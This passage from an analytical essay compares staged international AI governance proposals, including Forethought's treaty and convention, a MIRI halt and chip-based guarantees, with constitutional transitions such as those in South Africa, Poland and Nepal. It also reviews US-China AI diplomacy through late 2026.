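His answer about American strength is the least convincing. A promise to keep one's word offers little security, and delegates would have to agree on enforcement and put it in place before the balance of power changed. A month is also a very short time for the convention. Intelsat's members took 27 months to agree on permanent rules for one organisation, in a field that threatened nobody's survival. MacAskill says the convention could be extended and much of the drafting would happen beforehand, as he thinks it often does with national constitutions. He does not say what would apply if delegates ran out of time, so AI development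 would presumably resume without new rules.

The alternative he finds most compelling is to regulate all these matters as soon as possible. But he thinks rules written now would be made without AI's help and with less knowledge of what is coming, and that fewer politicians would support them. He also expects a planned convention to encourage earlier regulation, because research groups would have a date to prepare for. That is plausible, but governments could equally use a planned convention as an excuse to wait. He also considers separate conventions for separate subjects, but prefers to handle them together because the subjects affect each other and new ones may arise. He is open to giving other countries more power but doubts that the United States would accept it.

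One reader commented on the forum that the intelligence explosion may never happen, a problem MacAskill's list does not cover. Everyone could then spend years waiting for the convention while smaller dangers from gradual progress built up. The experts might also declare the threshold crossed because AI had passed some test, even though nothing dramatic was happening. The reader added that most world leaders do not expect an explosion and may see the treaty as a waste of time, though some might concede more because they think they will never have to keep their promises.

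MacAskill's reply about a slow explosion partly answers this, since a convention called too early would do little harm, but it does not address the harm from waiting. That harm depends on how much governments postpone until the convention, so the plan is safer if they postpone only questions they cannot yet answer and regulate known dangers in the meantime. The same uncertainty affects the treaty for an international project, but its 2045 deadline would force a renegotiation even if AGI had not arrived.

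## Whether constitutional experience carries over to an AI transition

Forethought modelled its treaty on Intelsat and hardly discusses national transitions, so any lesson for an AI treaty drawn from Poland or South Africa is an inference that goes beyond its work. Applying the five questions to the AI proposals is a quick way to find gaps in them.

### The five questions

Under the treaty MacAskill proposes in his paper for Forethought, the United States and eight allies would write the first text. He suggests that some of the other countries should first form a coalition so that they could bargain harder with the Americans. Hungary's opposition groups allied before their Round Table for much the same reason. China could join later but would not be a founder, because MacAskill presumes that the United States would refuse. Tunisia's settlement survived the exclusion of the old ruling party,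 but that party no longer had an army behind it. China has its own army and AI industry and could carry on outside the treaty.

Other researchers would begin with limits on AI instead of a shared project. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation, propose halting dangerous advances until work can continue without risks such as human extinction. They think no such agreement is viable without both the United States and China. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) describes limits that would pass through phases and expire after five years. Meanwhile, members would set up an organisation to judge when they could relax the limits.

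The proposals also differ in how much they commit their parties to. MacAskill's treaty would settle who may train large models, who profits and who votes on the AI's principles, while the other two mainly restrict one activity. Zulueta-Fülscher's advice to settle only what the parties need favours the narrower texts. However, members of a shared project would have more to lose by leaving it.

| Proposal | Who decides on the next stage | If they cannot agree |
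|---|---|---|
| Forethought's project | Members, by a vote the United States can veto | Interim terms probably continue |
| Forethought's convention | Delegates, with the United States likely to have the final say | AI development resumes |
| Scher and colleagues' halt | An executive council whose members each have a veto | The halt continues |
| *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* | All signatories, or a group they designate | The limits expire |

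A country that is ahead in AI gains if the default is for limits to expire, while countries that are behind gain if the default is for a halt to continue. In MacAskill's project, the United States would keep its 52 percent of the votes unless the members agreed on something else.

His treaty is weakest on enforcement. It makes enforcement a major decision, which needs two-thirds of the votes, so the United States could block any action against itself. Scher and colleagues would let their council order inspections of members suspected of cheating, but the inspections would depend on the suspected country letting inspectors in.

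### The case for staging

One of MacAskill's aims is to avoid permanent decisions, and he expects a small group of governments to reach agreement faster than a large one. He wants the project to have a temporary monopoly so that it can slow down or pause for a few months at dangerous moments. Forethought adds that later designers would know more.

The national cases support the idea that founders can correct early mistakes, as Poland's parties corrected their rule on choosing ministers. They give less support to the idea that knowledge determines what goes into the second text. Between the two stages, politicians learned a lot about how strong their rivals were. Nepal's large parties knew by 2015 that the Maoists could no longer fight and the Madhesis were divided, and used this to take back concessions. Better information about AI would help an honest drafter, but the strongest member would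 also learn from it how little it needed the others.

The third argument, that rivals can agree on a short text before a long one, has better evidence. South Africa's negotiators could not agree on the majority needed for a final constitution until they had settled who would write it. Governments that cannot agree on who should control superintelligence might still agree on how to report an accident, or on which test results would oblige them to meet again. But the strongest party may then decide whatever the short text leaves out, as Karzai did in Afghanistan after the Bonn Agreement omitted most rules on executive power.

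### When one side keeps getting stronger

Most of the successful settlements held because neither side could win alone before the second stage ended. In South Sudan the balance of power ended with Machar's arrest, but advanced AI could upset such a balance far more quickly and completely.

Forethought wants interim terms because the first project to build AGI might come to rule the world. It thinks this is more likely the faster progress is, the longer it lasts and the less it depends on outsiders. The project could then hand power back, for example by publishing its models, but "that would be the project's choice". Such power is also a reason to doubt interim terms, because the project's board could ignore the date on which it had promised to renegotiate. The same problem would arise inside the project if the United States took it over.

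The calculation of what a guarantee is worth to an outgoing ruler also applies to the eight allies. They would give up threats they can make now, such as withholding chipmaking machines, in return for a share of control worth 8 a year to them and, after five years, a permanent settlement worth 60. Each year there is some chance that the United States takes over the project and leaves them with nothing. In the first case this chance stays at 5 percent, and in the second it doubles every year, from 5 percent to 10, 20, 40 and 80, because the allies matter less to the United States as its lead grows.

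| | Risk stays at 5 percent | Risk doubles each year |
|---|---|---|
| Five years of shared control | 36.2 | 31.2 |
| Chance that the promise lasts until the renegotiation | 77 percent | 8 percent |
| Permanent settlement, allowing for that chance | 46.4 | 4.9 |
| Total | 82.6 | 36.1 |

If the allies could get 40 by refusing, the same amount the ruler could get by staying in power, they should accept in the first case and refuse in the second. A longer interim term would not help, because a sixth year of shared control would add only 0.7.

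But refusing also loses value as the American lead grows. Suppose refusing is worth 10 a year for as long as the United States needs the allies' machines, and the chance that it stops needing them starts at 25 percent and doubles each year. The allies can then expect about 21 in total (10 + 7.5 + 3.75), so they should sign even though the promise of renegotiation is almost worthless. Their signatures would therefore be poor evidence that the second stage would happen.

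These figures are invented, and the gloomy result comes from the doubling. Forethought also considers a case where progress slows, competitors soon catch up and existing governments cope, which would make the first column more accurate. Strong parties also sometimes restrain themselves. Hungary's governing coalition of 1994 could have written a constitution alone and chose not to, and the United States accepted the loss of its veto in Intelsat. In both cases, though, the stronger side risked little by being generous, whereas a government that believed its rivals might use superintelligence against it would risk much more by showing restraint.

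### Stickiness, speed and the missing court

Interim terms tend to last even where nobody becomes all-powerful, especially if they create institutions with staff. An international AI project would have staff, contractors, investors and very expensive data centres. Its board members would hold their seats under the interim terms, so they would have a reason to delay replacing those terms, as politicians in Libya and South Sudan did. MacAskill's 52 percent could therefore last much longer than he intends, and the negotiators should not accept it assuming that somebody will fix it later.

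Drafters of constitutional timetables also assume that a country will change little during the transition. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) has a chapter called "A century in a decade". At that pace, five years would bring as much change as fifty years do now, and the 27 months that Intelsat's members spent on their permanent agreement would bring more than twenty years' worth. An interim rule might then become obsolete before talks on replacing it began.

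Negotiators could tie the second stage to events instead of dates, as MacAskill does in part by starting his five-year clock when AGI arrives. Someone then has to certify that the event has happened. Libya's timetable began when the rebel council declared the country liberated, and Sudan's generals and civilians disagreed about the handover after a peace agreement restarted the transition. MacAskill would have a committee of experts decide when AGI has arrived, so the method of choosing them would matter as much as the definition of AGI.

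South Africa's Constitutional Court could reject the final text because the assembly's majority had more to lose by defying it than by obeying. No court has that power over the United States or China. A state can also leave a treaty much more easily than a province can leave a country. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* includes a withdrawal clause because a country outside the agreement might develop the most advanced AI. The paper would omit the clause if no outside country could do that, partly because such clauses in the ABM Treaty on missile defence and the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty have led to disputes.

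Even a new court might not be enough to check an AI that governs. In *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, Rost (2026) argues that theories of government assume rulers and ruled can roughly understand each other. He judges an imagined superintelligent AI with limited powers to govern against six standards, including accountability and the ability to correct mistakes, and finds that it fails four. He thinks better institutions could probably repair two of the failures, but that new theory is needed for the other two, which are that citizens could not follow the AI's reasons and could not effectively contest its power. He also finds that checks which normally work separately would weaken together, because they all depend on people being able to judge what the AI is doing.

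Rost writes about an AI that governs, while MacAskill proposes a human board that controls one, but the problem may still carry over. Afghan delegates could read the draft that Karzai's cabinet had altered. Countries outside the project, however, would get only restricted access to its AI, so their inspectors might have to judge the project's most capable systems using weaker ones.

### Replies to the objection

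Forethought's answers rely mostly on physical controls, which do not need a court to enforce them. The founders' shutdown switches resemble the default rule in South Africa, which put pressure on the negotiators because a breakdown would have hurt all of them. The switches would probably deter an open takeover, but they are less useful against a government that keeps finding reasons to postpone the renegotiation. An ally that used its switch would lose its own access to the AI, and few leaders would accept that over a missed deadline. Half the data centres would be on American soil, where the United States could disconnect the switches, and it could also build other centres outside the project.

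Dividing the trained models among the founders would give the allies a more regular kind of power, since they could hold back new models until talks began, without destroying anything. But even if the division were technically feasible, a country that had learned to train one model could train another. MacAskill's limit on training outside the project is meant to prevent that, but the United States could block its enforcement.

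Fixed votes would stop a country from gaining votes through population growth, but they limit only its power inside the board, and the objection concerns power outside it. They could also make the interim terms harder to replace. Intelsat's original members, by contrast, lost voting shares automatically as others joined, which accustomed the Americans to a smaller role before the final talks.

MacAskill's convention depends on governments negotiating before one country's lead becomes too great. But his two main reasons for staging support different timing, because delegates would know more if they met later and be more equal if they met earlier. Sudan's generals and civilians also signed their agreement when each side needed the other, and it lasted only until the civilians were about to take over as chair of the ruling council. An early signature therefore helps mainly if the members install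 the controls at the same time, before the lead grows.

Some researchers hope to build the controls into AI chips. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) considers chips that would enforce agreed rules on their own use. Countries might use them to keep any one state from pulling far ahead, or to guarantee that a stronger state would respect a weaker one's sovereignty. The paper describes both ideas as speculative. It describes some ways of keeping power balanced as relatively feasible and more likely to satisfy everyone, but as requiring a large sacrifice from whoever would otherwise win. A leading state may prefer to guarantee weaker states' sovereignty.

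The national cases suggest that this second kind of guarantee deserves more attention than it gets. Outgoing rulers were safest when they had protection their successors could not easily remove, and a share of the cabinet rarely gave them that. If chips could stop an army of machines from crossing a border, a small country might care less about its vote on the board. But the stronger state would probably design and make the chips, so the weaker one would need a way to check them.

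Forethought favours a coalition because its members could restrain each other. But it also notes that a coalition would have more military power than one country, include the whole chip supply chain and leave fewer rivals. A coalition would therefore give its other members a check on the United States, but make it harder for outsiders to put pressure on the group.

### What governments had agreed by December 2026

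No government had adopted anything like these proposals by early December 2026. The closest thing to a first step was a dialogue between the United States and China. Trump and Xi agreed in May to start talks on AI (Washington Examiner, *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*, 2026), and in September they created a dialogue on its risks and benefits and promised a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) points out that it was unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to tell the other. The White House said both sides would call the technology "super intelligence", but the Chinese announcement quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) still called it AI.

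The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump said some "joint guardrails" were necessary but gave no details, and Thorbecke notes in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) that China's official account covered the subject in one line. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans must take part in any major military decision involving AI. According to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent also wanted American companies to keep their lead, and the Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced chips that week.

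The dialogue is not the first stage of a two-stage process, because it has no legal force, no time limit and no process for producing a successor. The American government does not want it to grow into a system of binding rules. Michael Kratsios, the White House's director of science and technology policy, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (Stan 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that without agencies that can evaluate models, define thresholds and follow up, the leaders' endorsement will produce "a channel rather than a process".

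OpenAI made the most clearly staged proposal of the autumn. On 30 November it called on its competitors to accept limits on how far AI may surpass people, according to Faisal (2026), *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*. The limits could loosen as confidence in safety grew, and companies would have to prove their safeguards before crossing each threshold. The proposal binds no government, and the companies would have the same problem enforcing it among themselves.

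Trump and Xi were due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. A modest first text could define an AI incident and set a mandatory deadline, in hours, for reporting one. The two governments could agree on this without first settling who should control superintelligence.
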